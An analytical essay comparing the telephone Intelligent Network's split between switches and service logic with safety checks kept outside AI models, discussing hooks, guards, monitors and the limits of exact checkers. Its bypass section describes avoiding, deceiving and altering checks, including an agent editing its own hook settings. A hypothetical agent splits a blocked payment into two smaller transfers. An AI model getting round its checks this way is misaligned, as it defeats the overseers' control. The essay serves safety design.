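# Keeping safety logic outside learned AI models: what the telephone Intelligent Network's separation of services from switches suggests

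## The telephone problem, the AI problem and what a bypass is

The Intelligent Network (IN) is a telephone architecture that American telephone companies began to design in the mid-1980s. It moved the logic of certain services, such as freephone numbers, out of the switches that connect calls and into separate computers that the telephone company could program itself. Developers of AI systems now face a choice that looks similar. A chatbot or software agent refuses dangerous requests largely because of its training, and changing that behavior means retraining the model. But developers also run safety checks in ordinary software around the model, and someone other than the model's maker could in principle own and update those checks. How useful the telephone experience is as a guide depends on how alike a switch and a trained model are, and they differ in at least one large way.

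### Switches and the companies that made them

A telephone switch connects one line to another for the length of a call. In electromechanical exchanges, the rules for connecting calls were built into the wiring, so adding a rule often meant rewiring. The Bell System's first commercial electronic exchange, the No. 1 ESS, opened in Succasunna, New Jersey, in May 1965 and kept its rules in a memory that staff could change by swapping plug-in cards.

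The Bell Laboratories Record (1965) describes call handling as a series of small steps. The machine scans every line several times a second and compares the line's state with its state at the previous scan. If nothing has changed, the machine does nothing. If a receiver has come off the hook, the program directs the machine to send dial tone and then record each digit. Once the number is complete, the program follows one branch if the called line is busy and another if it is idle. When both parties hang up, the machine takes down the connection. The program contained some 100,000 instruction words, and roughly half of it dealt with the machine's own maintenance.

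Adding a service now meant writing new instructions. Two hundred Succasunna customers tried five new services, including abbreviated dialling and the automatic transfer of calls to another number. Call waiting, which signals a second caller to someone already on the phone, was not among the five, but it became the most popular service these switches offered, according to *1A Voice Storage System* (1982), a Bell Laboratories paper. *Stored Program Controlled Network* (1982), another Bell paper, reported that the No. 1 ESS and its successor by then served nearly half of all Bell subscribers.

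All of these services were part of the switch's own program, which the switch's manufacturer wrote. Redmond and Wade argue in *Just IN*, a history of telephone software, that this locked the operators in, because the manufacturers decided which services to develop and when to deliver them, and could charge more or less what they liked. The manufacturers sometimes also sold products that competed with the services the operators wanted. *The Magic of IN* (1993), written inside the British telephone company Mercury Communications, describes the problem from an operator's side. It explains that a switch has a part that makes the connections and a program that controls it, and that the two generally communicate in a proprietary protocol, so only the vendor can write the software on which new services depend. Each switch also held its own routing tables, so when a corporate customer with a private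 numbering plan added one site, staff had to update the table on every switch. Mercury wanted to break what it called the manufacturers' "stranglehold" and to own the rights to its services.

So putting the logic into software had made it easy to change, but only for the manufacturer. A company that builds a product on someone else's AI model is often in a similar position, because the model's maker can retrain it while the company mostly has to wait.

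### From IN/1 to the Capability Sets

The idea of keeping call logic in a shared computer predates the name "Intelligent Network". AT&T dated its first intelligent network service to 1980, when it automated calling cards, according to *Intelligent Services in the AT&T Switched Network* (1988). An expanded 800 service followed two years later, and *Stored Program Controlled Network* (Sheinbein and Weber, 1982) described it as the first nationwide use of the new call-control capabilities.

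The push for a common architecture came from the regional Bell companies, the local operators created by the break-up of AT&T. In February 1985 they asked the industry for information on what they called a feature node. According to Harju, Karttunen and Martikainen in *Introduction to intelligent networks*, the companies wanted to introduce services faster, choose from more suppliers and let outside firms offer services too. This effort produced the first architecture, IN/1. Redmond and Wade date IN/1 to 1985 and its successor, IN/2, to late 1986; Harju and colleagues put each about a year later.

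In IN/1, a switch that recognised a freephone number, for example, would pause the call and query the separate computer for the real destination. The designers wanted to add services without changing the switch software, but Harju and colleagues note that a new IN/1 service still required updates to both the switch and the separate computer. IN/2 was meant to fix this. Every switch would carry a set of general-purpose actions, such as joining two lines, and an operator would combine them into new services without any new switch software.

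That turned out to be too much at once, and the risks were mainly financial. Bellcore, the Bell companies' joint research organisation, fell back on a reduced version, IN/1+, which covered only voice-type services and had a target date of 1991. Bellcore dropped that too in about 1989, amid worries about the load on the signalling network and after too few manufacturers had taken part. A forum with several manufacturers then drew up the Advanced Intelligent Network (AIN). Redmond and Wade date its Release 1 standards to 1990 and call them aspirational, with the smaller Releases 0.1 and 0.2 as steps that manufacturers could build. The Network Reliability Council's *Advanced Intelligent Network Subteam Final Report* (1996), written for the American telecommunications regulator, applies the name only to networks that service providers and their customers can quickly program with new services.

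At the same time, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) developed international standards in stages called Capability Sets. The first dates from March 1993 and is described in *Introduction to intelligent network capability set 1* (ITU, 1993). ITU members spent the next two years refining that set until manufacturers could implement it, without adding capabilities (ITU, 1997). The second set followed in September 1997 (ITU, 1997), the third in 1999 with *Introduction to Intelligent Network Capability Set 3* (ITU, 1999), and the fourth in 2001 (ITU, 2001).

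The false starts matter for the AI case because outside logic can act on a call only if the switch has places where it can attach. Harju and colleagues call these places "hooks", and only the manufacturers could build them in.

### The parts of an AI system

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also uses the word "hook" for much the same thing in its coding agent, Claude Code. Looking at the parts of such a system helps show where the hooks go.

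The central component is a learned model, whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in two stages. Pre-training on a huge body of text gives the model its general abilities, and post-training adapts it to what users want. Post-training largely determines whether and when the model refuses harmful requests (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026, *Localizing Safety Alignment*). The company that deploys the model usually adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions in ordinary language that the model receives before the user's message.

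A model by itself only produces output such as text. The harness, which is ordinary software, passes it inputs, returns its outputs and carries out its tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to do something, such as run a command or edit a file. No command runs and no file changes until the harness acts, so other software can intervene first.

Suppose someone asks a coding agent to free up disk space, and the model proposes `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. If the folder should be kept, several things might save it.

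| Place | What could stop the deletion | Apart from the main model? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training that makes the model likely to ask first | No |
| System prompt | An instruction to ask first | No, since the model itself has to follow it |
| User's request, on its way in | A second model that judges the request | Yes |
| Tool call, before it runs | A script that rejects certain commands | Yes |
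| Tool call, before it runs | A second model that judges the command | Yes |
| Record of the session | A monitor that reads it afterwards | Yes, though too late for this folder |

The outside layer is everything in the table that runs separately from the main model and can be changed without retraining it. The system prompt is a borderline case because anyone with access can rewrite it in a minute, but it works only if the model follows it.

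The layer has two kinds of component, rule checks and guards. A rule check is ordinary code that always gives the same verdict on the same input. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* likens a traditional rules engine to a checklist. Anthropic's guide to hooks works through this same deletion. Before the command runs, the harness passes it to a short script, which finds `rm -rf` in it and returns a code that means "block". The harness then cancels the call and sends the reason back to the model. A guard is a learned model. In the same product, a hook can send the proposed action to another Claude model, Haiku by default, which returns a yes or a no. Anthropic's reference pages give a fixed list of events at which the harness can run such checks, including the start of a session, the arrival of a user's prompt and, with one exception, every tool call.

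Developers tend to use several of these at once. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this defence-in-depth, which means putting safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of any one does less damage.

### A program can be read, a model has to be tested

The two architectures are similar, but their central components, the switch and the learned model, are different. A switch follows a written program with a list of states. The Intelligent Network made that list formal. Redmond and Wade describe one model for the calling side and one for the called side, each a finite set of stages such as routing and release. Switch programs had faults, and services sometimes interfered with one another in unplanned ways. Still, an engineer with enough patience could read the instructions to find out what a switch would do in a given state.

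Nobody can yet do this with the weights of a large model. Developers know its behaviour mostly from testing, and a test covers only the cases that somebody thought to include. Tests of refusals have to check both whether the model answers harmful requests and whether it turns down harmless ones that look suspicious.

It would help if trained safety sat in one place, like a program card that staff could pull out and replace, but the evidence that it does is mixed. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a place in five open models of roughly one to seven billion weights. They identified the main directions in which safety training had shifted the weights. Then they trained the models further on maths problems with 20 per cent harmful examples mixed in, and removed the part of the new weight changes that lay along those directions.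 If the directions had been specific to safety, this should have reduced harmful behaviour without hurting maths performance, but both fell together. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is "highly entangled" with general learning.

Zong and colleagues found more structure than that. They copied weights from a safety-trained model into the model it was trained from, then tested the hybrid on harmful prompts that the safety-trained model had refused and the original had answered. Each layer of such a model has an attention part, which relates the words of a text to one another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. In one pair of models, copying all the feed-forward weights made the hybrid refuse 19, 17 and 27 prompts in three sets of 30, while copying the attention weights made it refuse 5, 2 and 10. Layers 8 to 11 were the best single block to copy in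 all six searches across two pairs of models. So refusal is not spread evenly through the model. But copying more blocks sometimes reduced the number of refusals, and copying all the feed-forward weights also made the hybrid from the first pair refuse 11 of 30 harmless prompts.

These results are compatible, because refusal can sit mostly in certain layers while those layers also do much of the model's other work. All of the models were small by current standards, and larger ones may behave differently. There is no known way yet to extract trained refusal from a model and run it as a separate program, as the telephone companies did with freephone routing. A developer can write new safety logic outside the model while leaving the trained logic inside. Only the rule checks are programs in the sense that a switch's program was. A guard is also a learned model, so moving a judgement to it from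 the main model changes who can replace that judgement but doesn't make it easier to read.

### Three kinds of bypass

A bypass is any way a forbidden result occurs despite the outside layer. There are three kinds, and each requires a different remedy.

The first kind of bypass is avoiding the layer, which happens when an action takes a path on which no check runs. In an example from Anthropic's own guide, a hook attached to the file-editing tools does not run when the model changes a file through a shell command instead. The layer is also avoided when a check crashes and the harness continues anyway.

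In the second kind of bypass, deceiving the layer, the check runs but gives the wrong result. The script that looks for `rm -rf` will pass a harmless-looking command that starts a program, even if that program deletes the same folder. Attackers have got trained models to drop their refusals by adding odd strings of text or by rewriting requests as code or mathematics. A guard is also a trained model, so there is little reason to think it is immune.

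Altering the layer means changing the check itself, its settings or the data it relies on. In Claude Code, one line in a settings file turns off the user's hooks, though hooks that an organisation manages centrally keep running unless the central settings disable them too. Anthropic tells users that they can edit their hooks by hand or ask Claude to do it, so a model with permission to edit files may be able to edit the file that holds its own checks.

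A bypass does not require bad intent. A user may attack the system, or a web page may contain planted instructions, but a model that is only trying to finish its task can also take an unchecked path because the checked one was blocked. The telephone record offers limited reassurance here, because an ordinary caller could do little more than dial, press the hook and hang up. A model that can write and run programs has far more ways around a check, so each decision about the layer, from which rules go into it to who owns it, has to withstand avoidance, deception and alteration.

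## How a call was handled after the split

The leading digits of an ordinary telephone number identify a switch and the rest identify a line on that switch, so the caller's switch can route the call without consulting anything else. A freephone number doesn't identify a line, so the network has to translate it before routing the call. Companies first programmed these translations into every switch, until the tables became too cumbersome to maintain, according to Lu's *Toward the PSTN/Internet Inter-Networking* (1998). By then, number translation made up most of the extra services that telephone networks delivered, so a freephone call is a fair example of what the Intelligent Network mainly did.

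### One freephone call

Suppose a caller in Denver dials 800-555-0199, the number of an airline with a reservations office in Chicago. As with any other call, the telephone sends the digits to the local switch as tones or pulses, and the switch stores them until the number is complete.

The switch then compares the number with its triggers, which are conditions stored in the switch. Here the condition is that the number begins with 800. A switch that can act on triggers is called a service switching point. When the number meets the condition, the switch suspends the call, keeping the caller's line and the digits but making no onward connection. It uses an entry in its trigger table to compose a query.

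The switch sends the query to the service control point, the separate computer that holds the service's logic. The query travels over the signalling network, a data network that carries messages between machines, not speech. In an early patent on the method, reproduced by uspto.report, the query consists of the dialled number and a code for the area where the call began. Later versions could hold more information. *InitialDP operation*, from the mobile standards body 3GPP, describes a mobile query with fields for the called and calling numbers, the category of caller, the location and any number that redirected the call. The switch leaves a field empty if it has nothing to put in it.

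The service control point looks up the airline's record, which can contain more than one entry. CenturyLink's *8XX Database Query Service*, a 2015 product page from the American operator, lists routing by the caller's number, the time of day, the day of the week, the date or a percentage split. For example, the airline could send evening calls to Phoenix or divide its callers between two offices.

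The answer contains a code for the long-distance company that will carry the call. If the airline's record includes the ordinary number behind the freephone one, the answer can also contain that number, such as 312-555-0142. The instructions are, in Lu's word, "obeyed" at the switch, which resumes the call and selects a circuit towards the right carrier. From there the call proceeds much like an ordinary call to Chicago.

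The airline pays for the call. *Toll Free Service Access Codes* (2000), an order from the FCC, the American regulator, describes a system in which subscribers agree in advance to pay for every call to their freephone number. CenturyLink charges separately for the lookup, billing the company whose switch sent the query. In the ITU's version of the protocol, the control point can also send the switch instructions about charging.

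Even when a call involves the control point, the switch handles most of it, from collecting the digits to taking down the connection. If a call matches no trigger, the switch handles all of it without notifying the control point.

The outside lookup changed who could alter the result. Before 1993, American local phone companies identified the carrier from the three digits after the 800, so a business that changed carriers also had to change its number. That year the FCC ordered a central database. Switches began to query it with the whole number, and a business could then keep its number and have only its record changed.

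### The call model and its triggers

A switch handling a freephone call needs to pause only once, just after dialling. Other services come in later. Call forwarding from a busy line, for instance, is needed only once the switch finds that the line is busy. So the designers had to define all the points at which a switch could stop and send a query, without reference to any particular service.

The call model is a state machine, meaning a fixed list of stages and the permitted moves between them, and it has two halves. The originating half follows the caller's side from idle, through collecting and analysing the digits, routing and alerting, to the conversation. The terminating half follows the called party's side from idle, through selecting the line and ringing it, to the conversation. Each half also has a stage for exceptions. Because there are two halves, the caller's services and the called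 party's services can each attach to their own side of the same call.

The moments at which a switch may pause are called detection points. A 3GPP list from December 2003 has 22 of them, including the end of dialling, failure to find a route, a busy line, no answer, an answer and a hang-up. Some exist only because of mobile phones, such as a change in the caller's position during the call. The Network Reliability Council notes that the model does not depend on the requirements of any specific service. A manufacturer could therefore build the detection points into a switch without knowing what an operator would later do with them.

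A detection point does nothing until someone arms it, usually with a condition attached. By 1996, Bellcore and the ITU had between them defined 24 triggers, and the industry was already arguing over whether outside companies should be able to use them. Most triggers applied to a single line or subscriber, but some applied to a whole switch. A freephone trigger, for example, has to cover every caller because anyone may dial an 800 number. The Council warned that one error in a service with a switch-wide trigger could cause a major outage.

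3GPP's *Detection Points (DPs)* distinguishes two ways of arming a point. Permanent arming comes from stored data and lasts until the operator withdraws that data. When a call reaches a permanently armed point and meets its conditions, the switch pauses and opens an exchange with the control point. During that exchange, the control point can arm further points for that call only. The switch disarms each of these once the call has reached it, and disarms the rest when the call ends. In the airline's case, the control point could send the Chicago number and ask the switch to arm the busy point. If the Chicago line is busy, the switch pauses again, and the control point replies with the Phoenix number. The control point can also ask only to be notified, in which case the switch reports the event and continues without waiting. If a point is not armed, the switch continues with the call.

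The matching is crude. The switch checks whether the dialled number starts with any of up to ten stored digit strings. The standard does not specify the order in which the switch checks them, so if "0800" and "0800123" are used for different services, a number starting with 0800123 might start either one. The standard warns operators against this. Even so, a person with the list and the dialled number can work out whether a query will follow.

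### Loading data, building services and speaking to callers

Three other parts support the switch and the control point. One of them, the service management system, loads the data but takes no part in calls. In the American freephone system of 2000, about 200 certified organisations created and edited customers' records in one central database, which periodically sent copies to regional control points. Local telephone companies owned most of these control points. According to Somos's interface specification, the management system turns each customer's requirements into a routing tree, and the control point's database accepts updates only from that system.

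Operators build new services with a tool called the service creation environment. It offers ready-made actions, such as creating a connection, joining two connections or collecting information from a caller, which the operator combines into a program for the control point. Redmond and Wade point out that the standards did not cover this tool. The control point's vendor normally supplied a proprietary one, so operators who no longer depended on the switch manufacturers' software to create services now depended on that vendor's.

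The intelligent peripheral plays recorded announcements to callers and collects digits from them, and some versions recognise speech. Lu describes how it works for a calling card, which lets people charge a call to their own account from any telephone. The control point instructs the switch to connect the caller briefly to the peripheral. The peripheral plays a prompt, records the account number and PIN, and sends them to the control point, which can check them against its database. The control point then instructs the switch to drop the temporary connection and let the call proceed.

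### A profile that travels with the subscriber

A mobile phone can connect to a switch that belongs to another company. Suppose a firm in Brussels lets its staff dial four-digit extensions from their mobiles, and an employee visiting Lisbon dials 4021. The Portuguese switch has no entry for that number.

CAMEL, short for Customised Applications for Mobile network Enhanced Logic, is the 3GPP standard for this situation. Its purpose is to let an operator provide its own services to subscribers who are roaming on other networks. The home operator stores a profile for each subscriber and sends it to the network that the subscriber is visiting. For outgoing calls, 3GPP's *Description of CAMEL Subscriber Data* includes these items in the profile:

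- the detection points at which the switch must pause;
- the conditions for sending a query, which can include the length of the dialled number (four digits, in this example);
- the address of the service control point, which anyone able to alter the profile could redirect;
- a service key, which identifies the service to run;
- the default handling, which tells the switch whether to continue or release the call if the exchange with the control point fails.

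The Lisbon switch therefore pauses the call, finds that the number has four digits and sends a query to Brussels. The control point there returns the full number of the colleague at extension 4021, and the switch connects the call. 3GPP's *Definitions and abbreviations* specifies that the home network sets the service key and that the visited network passes it on unchanged. This lets the Portuguese company take part in a service without knowing what the service does.

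The visited network does have to support CAMEL, though, because the home operator can't make a foreign switch send a query that the switch has no software to send. If the visited network supports only an earlier version of CAMEL, or none, the home operator can decide for each subscriber whether to bar calls, handle them normally or do something else.

### What the split depends on

In every case so far, the control point can act on a call only after a switch has sent it a query about that call. As a partial exception, 3GPP's *Description of CAMEL BCSMs* allows a control point to start a new call itself, but a switch still has to set the call up.

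The arrangement works only if the switch recognises the trigger every time and then follows the instructions it receives. Telephone engineers could largely count on both because both were written into the switch's program, but they still had to test. The Network Reliability Council found that manufacturers had implemented different subsets of the AIN requirements, and it thought switches were unlikely to behave identically.

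Freephone service also had a protection that safety rules generally lack. A switch that skipped the lookup could not route the call, and people would soon complain. A company can even hand the call to CenturyLink without a query, and CenturyLink will run the query and bill for it. Call barring, which stops calls to certain numbers, lacks this protection. If the switch fails to send the query, the forbidden call goes through, possibly without anyone noticing. A check on an AI agent's actions resembles call barring, because a command that deletes a folder works without the check. The long success of freephone lookups is therefore weaker evidence for an outside safety layer than it first appears.

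### The same parts around a learned model

Most of the telephone parts have a recognisable counterpart in an AI system.

| Telephone network | AI system |
|---|---|
| Switch, as the machine that handles the call | Learned model, which proposes each step, and harness, which carries it out |
| Service switching point, as the part that pauses and sends the query | Harness |
| Call model and detection points | The harness's fixed list of events, such as a new prompt or a tool call |
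| Trigger | A setting that attaches a check to an event or a tool |
| Query | The proposed action or text, with whatever context the harness adds |
| Service control point | A rule check or a guard |
| Instruction returned | Allow or block, sometimes with a reason |
| Subscriber profile | A settings file for one user or organisation |
| Service management system | Whatever distributes new rules to the checks |
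| Service creation environment | Tools for writing and testing rules |
| Intelligent peripheral | A prompt that asks the user to confirm |

The switch appears twice because its work is split between two parts of an AI system. A telephone switch both handled the call and sent the query about it. In a coding agent, the model chooses the next step and the harness executes it, so a designer has to decide which of them sends the query.

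A developer could rely on the model to trigger the check, by writing in the system prompt that it must submit every deletion to a checking tool before going ahead. The model's learned tendency to follow that instruction might well hold most of the time, but no one could guarantee it. Even without an attacker, a model that mistakes an important folder for temporary files is likely to treat the deletion as routine, and so to skip the check in the very case for which the developer wrote the rule.

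A developer can write the harness to run a check before every tool call and enforce the result, regardless of what the model outputs. The harness is therefore the part that has to be as reliable as the switch was, and an assessor can inspect it much as an engineer could inspect a switch's program.

The idea of arming a point for one call also applies to AI systems. If a guard flags a user's request as suspicious, the outside layer could have the harness either submit each later action in that session for approval or just log it, while other sessions run as usual.

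The comparison is weaker for conditions that depend on meaning. The switch could test exactly whether a number began with 800, which was the whole freephone condition. A harness can test just as exactly whether the model has called the deletion tool, but it can't tell by matching a pattern whether the folder matters to the user. The safer design is probably to send a query for every action of a given type and let the check judge what the action means for the user, though this would take many more queries than a telephone network would have needed.

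A switch could pause at many points within a call because the stages of the call were part of its own program. An ordinary harness can pause before an input reaches the model and after an output leaves it, but it has no detection points in between.

A telephone call ends when the control point releases it, but after a blocked tool call, the model may propose another way to do the same thing. The harness therefore has to send a query about each new proposal.

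## Deciding which safety rules can leave the model

The telephone services that were easiest to move out of the switch needed a few digits and one decision. For a freephone call, the control point translated the dialed number into another number before the switch connected the call. For a calling-card call, it checked an account number and a PIN against its records. Neither lookup depended on what the two people later said to each other.

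Call waiting, which interrupts an existing call, was harder to move out of the switch. The switch has to signal the new call, hold the old one, connect the new caller and be ready to swap back. Redmond and Wade report that call waiting, call transfer and conference calls caused difficulty in the ITU's second Capability Set because each changes the connections of an existing call. The control point used a standard, simplified view of what a switch could do, which suited setting up calls better than rearranging them.

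The telephone company wanted to know whether a calling card user was entitled to charge the account, but the control point checked only whether the caller knew the right digits. This substitution made the check simple, and the company accepted that a thief with the PIN would pass. Many safety rules for AI systems need a similar substitution before they can move out of the model, and much of the risk depends on how closely the new check matches the original rule.

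In 1988, Charles Head thought the control point was a suitable place to introduce and develop new services. But according to Redmond and Wade, he expected services to move back into the switch once they had been proven technically and economically, partly because using a separate computer slowed things down. Freephone lookups, at least, did not all move back, since CenturyLink was still selling them in 2015. They probably stayed outside the switch because customers' records kept changing and many companies needed the same records.

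An outside safety check also takes time, so developers will be tempted to train a well-proven rule into the model and drop the check. The telephone comparison does not hold here, because a service moved back into the switch would still have been a written program, while a rule trained into a model becomes only a tendency. Developers who train the rule in therefore have good reason to keep the outside check too.

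### When a perfect check is possible

Speed affects where it is convenient to put a rule, but a rule can leave the model only if something outside the model can apply it correctly. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, use mathematics to determine whether this is possible for an idealised model.

They treat a model as a program that takes a prompt and a random seed and produces an output, and a policy as a set of forbidden outputs. They define a guard as any program that reads a prompt and an output and always returns either "block" or "pass". This definition covers rule checks as well as learned guards, so "checker" is a less confusing word. A checker is sound if it blocks every forbidden output (no misses) and permissive if it passes every permitted output (no false alarms). An exact checker is both. Soundness alone is trivial to achieve by blocking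 everything, as is permissiveness by passing everything.

Theorem 1 covers a model that can produce every finite string of text. An exact checker exists for such a model if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can take any string and correctly determine, in finite time, whether the policy forbids it.

If a program decides the policy, a developer can use that program as the checker. Conversely, a developer with an exact checker can build a program that decides the policy. Given a string, the program tries every combination of prompt and seed in turn until the model produces that string. It needs such a prompt because an exact checker only has to be right about outputs the model can give to the prompt in question. The search always ends, since the model can produce every string. The program then passes the prompt and the string to the checker, whose answer must be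 correct. An undecidable policy therefore cannot have an exact checker.

Every checker for an undecidable policy is wrong about infinitely many outputs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could attach a list of those outputs with the right answers, and the patched checker would decide the policy. A sound checker's only errors are blocking permitted outputs, so it blocks infinitely many of them. This is also true when the checker is a large language model, because a language model is a program.

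A ban on programs that delete a particular folder is undecidable. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. We can wrap any program in a second one that runs it with all its outside actions switched off and deletes the folder if, and only if, it finishes. A checker that could always predict the deletion could therefore also tell whether the original program finishes, which Turing proved impossible. Amer and colleagues use this construction to prove that every policy that judges programs only by their actions is undecidable, unless it forbids all programs or none.

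Other policies are easy to enforce. A checker can scan an output for banned phrases in one pass. It can also enforce a ban on programs that delete the folder within their first thousand steps by running each program for a thousand steps in a sandbox.

### Watching actions instead of reading programs

However, a monitor can protect a folder without predicting what a program will do. It runs alongside the program, receives each action before it takes effect, and can stop the program at that point. It decides whether to do so based on that action and all the earlier ones. By Theorem 2, an exact monitor exists if and only if the set of forbidden action sequences is decidable. The proof is similar to that of Theorem 1.

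When a rule forbids a named action, such as a deletion, a monitor can easily enforce it by stopping the program if its next action is a deletion and otherwise letting it continue. The monitor never has to work out in advance whether the program would reach a deletion. Amer and colleagues take this as a reason to stop an agent's harmful actions at the point where they would leave the system, instead of trying to predict them from what the agent writes.

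The result depends on three demanding conditions: someone has to list the harmful actions in a form a machine can match, the monitor has to receive every action, and it has to be able to stop each one. Whether a real harness meets the last two depends on where its developer places the checks.

A monitor also loses its advantage when the harm lies in what text means or does. Writing a file is an ordinary action, but the file may contain a malicious program. To stop its delivery, the monitor has to judge the file's contents, which is the same problem the checker had. If another monitor controls the machine that later runs the file, it can stop the harmful action, but no such monitor exists when the recipient is a person reading instructions.

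### How far the theorems reach

Theorem 1 assumes a model that can produce any string, so strictly it does not apply to deployed models, which stop at a maximum length. Under a length limit the number of possible outputs is finite, so an exact checker exists in principle, as an enormous table of answers. No general procedure can produce that table from the length limit alone, but Amer and colleagues say explicitly that this does not show that an exact checker for any particular model is unavailable, or even resource-intensive. The theorem is more useful for distinguishing rules that a simple program can apply at any length from rules for which nobody should expect such a program.

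The theorem also concerns the number of errors, not how often they occur, and even infinitely many errors can be rare in use. For any policy and any expected mix of outputs, there is a sound checker with an arbitrarily low false-alarm rate. One could list enough strings to cover almost everything the model is likely to produce, pass the permitted ones and block everything else. The hard part is finding out which listed strings are permitted, because no single algorithm can do that for every list if the policy is undecidable. The error rates of actual guards have to be measured.

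A low average error is less reassuring when an attacker can choose the outputs. Amer and colleagues give α × σ × λ as a lower bound on the expected loss per use, where α is the share of uses that come from an attacker, σ is the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the checker, and λ is the smallest loss that such an output causes. If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds one time in ten and does a million dollars of damage each time, the expected loss is at least 10 dollars per use. The bound holds however well the checker performs on ordinary traffic, and it also applies to decidable policies if the checker is imperfect.

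### A transfer limit of 500 dollars

An AI agent that pays a customer's bills might have the rule "No transfer above 500 dollars". The harness passes each proposed transfer to a short script, which blocks it if the amount is above 500. The script can apply the rule exactly because the action has a name and the amount is a number.

A fraudulent invoice then arrives for 998 dollars. The script blocks the payment, and the agent, still trying to settle the bill, sends 499 dollars twice. The script correctly allows both transfers, because the rule permits them. The bank presumably wanted to limit how much money could leave the account before a person noticed, but its rule did not do that. Amer and colleagues argue more generally that even perfect enforcement of a policy does not show that the policy captures what safety requires.

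A better rule would be "No more than 500 dollars in any one day". Ordinary code can still apply it exactly, since it only has to add and compare amounts. But the script now needs stored state, meaning a record that persists between checks and counts every completed transfer, including those from earlier sessions. If several copies of the agent are running, they all need to use the same total. Otherwise, two transfers that arrive at the same moment could both pass because the total does not yet include either one.

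Someone also has to decide whether the limit applies per customer, per agent or per recipient. The rule may miss a monthly standing order for 499 dollars, or a gift card that the agent buys through a shopping tool, unless the person writing it thought to count these as transfers. A programmer can easily close each of these gaps after noticing it.

Lowering the limit could also cause harm, because the agent might then be unable to pay 600 dollars for an urgent repair. Amer and colleagues argue more broadly that nobody should assume that blocking an output is harmless, because the output might have been a warning or a remedy that someone needed. They offer this as a possibility to assess, and the theorems do not show how often it happens.

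No script can enforce the rule "Give no help that enables serious harm" the way one enforced the transfer limit. The same explanation of how an infection spreads could help a nurse or a poisoner, depending on who reads it, what they already know and what they do next. The closest result in the paper is that no program can decide which messages would lead to a harmful action by an idealised recipient, one who carries out any instructions exactly and has unlimited time and memory. Real people are not like that, and Amer and colleagues warn that the result is not a theorem about persuasion.

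The harm rule does not define a set of forbidden outputs, which it must do before anyone can ask whether it is decidable, until someone settles what counts as help, how serious the harm must be and how likely. Two careful people would probably settle these questions differently, so there is no agreed answer for a check to match exactly. Amer and colleagues recommend writing such a rule as a tolerated error rate, under a stated pattern of use and against a stated attacker.

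A user can do with text what the two transfers did with money, by asking for several pieces of information that are each acceptable and combining them afterwards. The paper excludes such combinations from its analysis. To catch them, a check would need a record of earlier requests. It would also have to judge whether the combined information is acceptable, which is much harder than adding 499 and 499.

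### Three groups of rules

Rules about named actions and resources can move to ordinary code. They include spending limits, lists of folders an agent may not change, lists of approved recipients, and requirements that a person confirm an action. A script can apply these rules using the fields of a tool call and some stored data. These rules most resemble freephone lookups, and there seems to be little reason to rely on a model's training alone for any of them.

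Safety rules that depend on meaning can move out of the main model only to a guard. These include bans on harassment, helping with weapons, revealing what a client said in confidence, and deleting folders that matter to the user. The guard adds a second judgement to the main model's own, but each will sometimes be wrong.

A designer can often derive a rule about names from a rule about meaning. For example, "delete nothing important" might become "delete nothing outside the temporary folder unless the user confirms". Location stands in for importance here, as the calling card's PIN stood in for the account holder. The new rule will delay some harmless deletions and fail to protect important files left in the temporary folder. It is still worth having, because it works the same way every time and leaves the guard with fewer cases to judge.

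Training has to guide the model's behavior in cases for which nobody wrote a rule. For example, an agent booking a hotel might come across a page that exposes other guests' passport details by mistake. It could copy the details, ignore them or tell the user about the leak, and which it does depends largely on its training. A harness can refuse any type of action not on an approved list, which is sensible for an agent with access to money or important files. But this agent only needs to read a page and write a message, and it must be allowed to do both to book a hotel.

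There is no sharp line between rules that depend on meaning and cases that no rule lists. A developer can give a guard a broad instruction, such as to block anything a careful employee would refuse to do, and the guard may well stop the model from copying passport details. But a guard that returns only a verdict cannot choose a better step for the model. It also has nothing to block when the fault is an omission, such as failing to mention the leak. In the telephone network, a call that matched no trigger proceeded under the switch's own program, which engineers could read. In an AI system, the model's trained behaviour handles such cases, so the cases that the outside layer does not cover are also the hardest to inspect.

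### The case for keeping more inside the model

Some developers have ambitious plans for training, and there is a good case for them. In September 2026, Microsoft AI opened a public consultation on its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft standard for the behaviour of its own MAI models. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) explains that the code ranks above the policies of companies that deploy the models, and that those policies rank above users' preferences. Under the code, models must never resist interruption or shutdown, and text from tools, files, websites or other AI systems has no authority by default. A model should also fail at its task if success would meaningfully violate the code.

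The clause about failing is probably the best argument for training. An outside check blocks one step at a time, and a model whose training rewards finishing the job may keep proposing other steps until one gets through, as the agent that split the invoice did. If the model had learned to stop and report the problem, the second rule, which keeps running totals, would almost never have been needed. A harness can end a session after a set number of blocked steps, but it cannot make the model inclined to give up at the right moment.

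Training also provides some protection where nobody has installed a check because, as Hennis notes, the code follows the model, not the product. And it avoids the delay of an extra query, which was part of why Head expected services to return to the switch.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a comparable document for Claude, which it calls a constitution. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, quotes Anthropic in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) as saying that the document's content "directly shapes Claude's behavior" through training. He objects to the passages that treat Claude's moral status as uncertain, and fears that models trained on them will be very hard to control. Suleyman and Anthropic disagree about what to put in such a document, but both assume that training on one has a large effect. Their dispute is also a reason to want a safety layer outside the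 model. If a model's maker can train in conduct that other people consider dangerous, those people need a safeguard that the maker does not control.

Microsoft's own statements about its draft code answer much of the case for training. According to Hennis, Microsoft presents the draft as a "north star", not as a guarantee of how its models perform today or a substitute for internal or external safety processes. Microsoft was not yet using the draft to train models in September, and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027. Even then, companies that deploy the models will have to test whether they follow the code. Hennis advises these companies to treat the code as evidence rather than as a control, though some of its clauses are specific enough to test.

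The draft's limited scope is another weakness for the deploying company. The draft does not cover other models that Microsoft only uses or hosts. Switching a product from one model to another may therefore unintentionally change its trained rules, but a spending limit in the harness would stay the same.

A designer can usually split a rule between the model and ordinary code outside it. For most of the draft's clauses on human control, ordinary code could enforce one part but not the rest.

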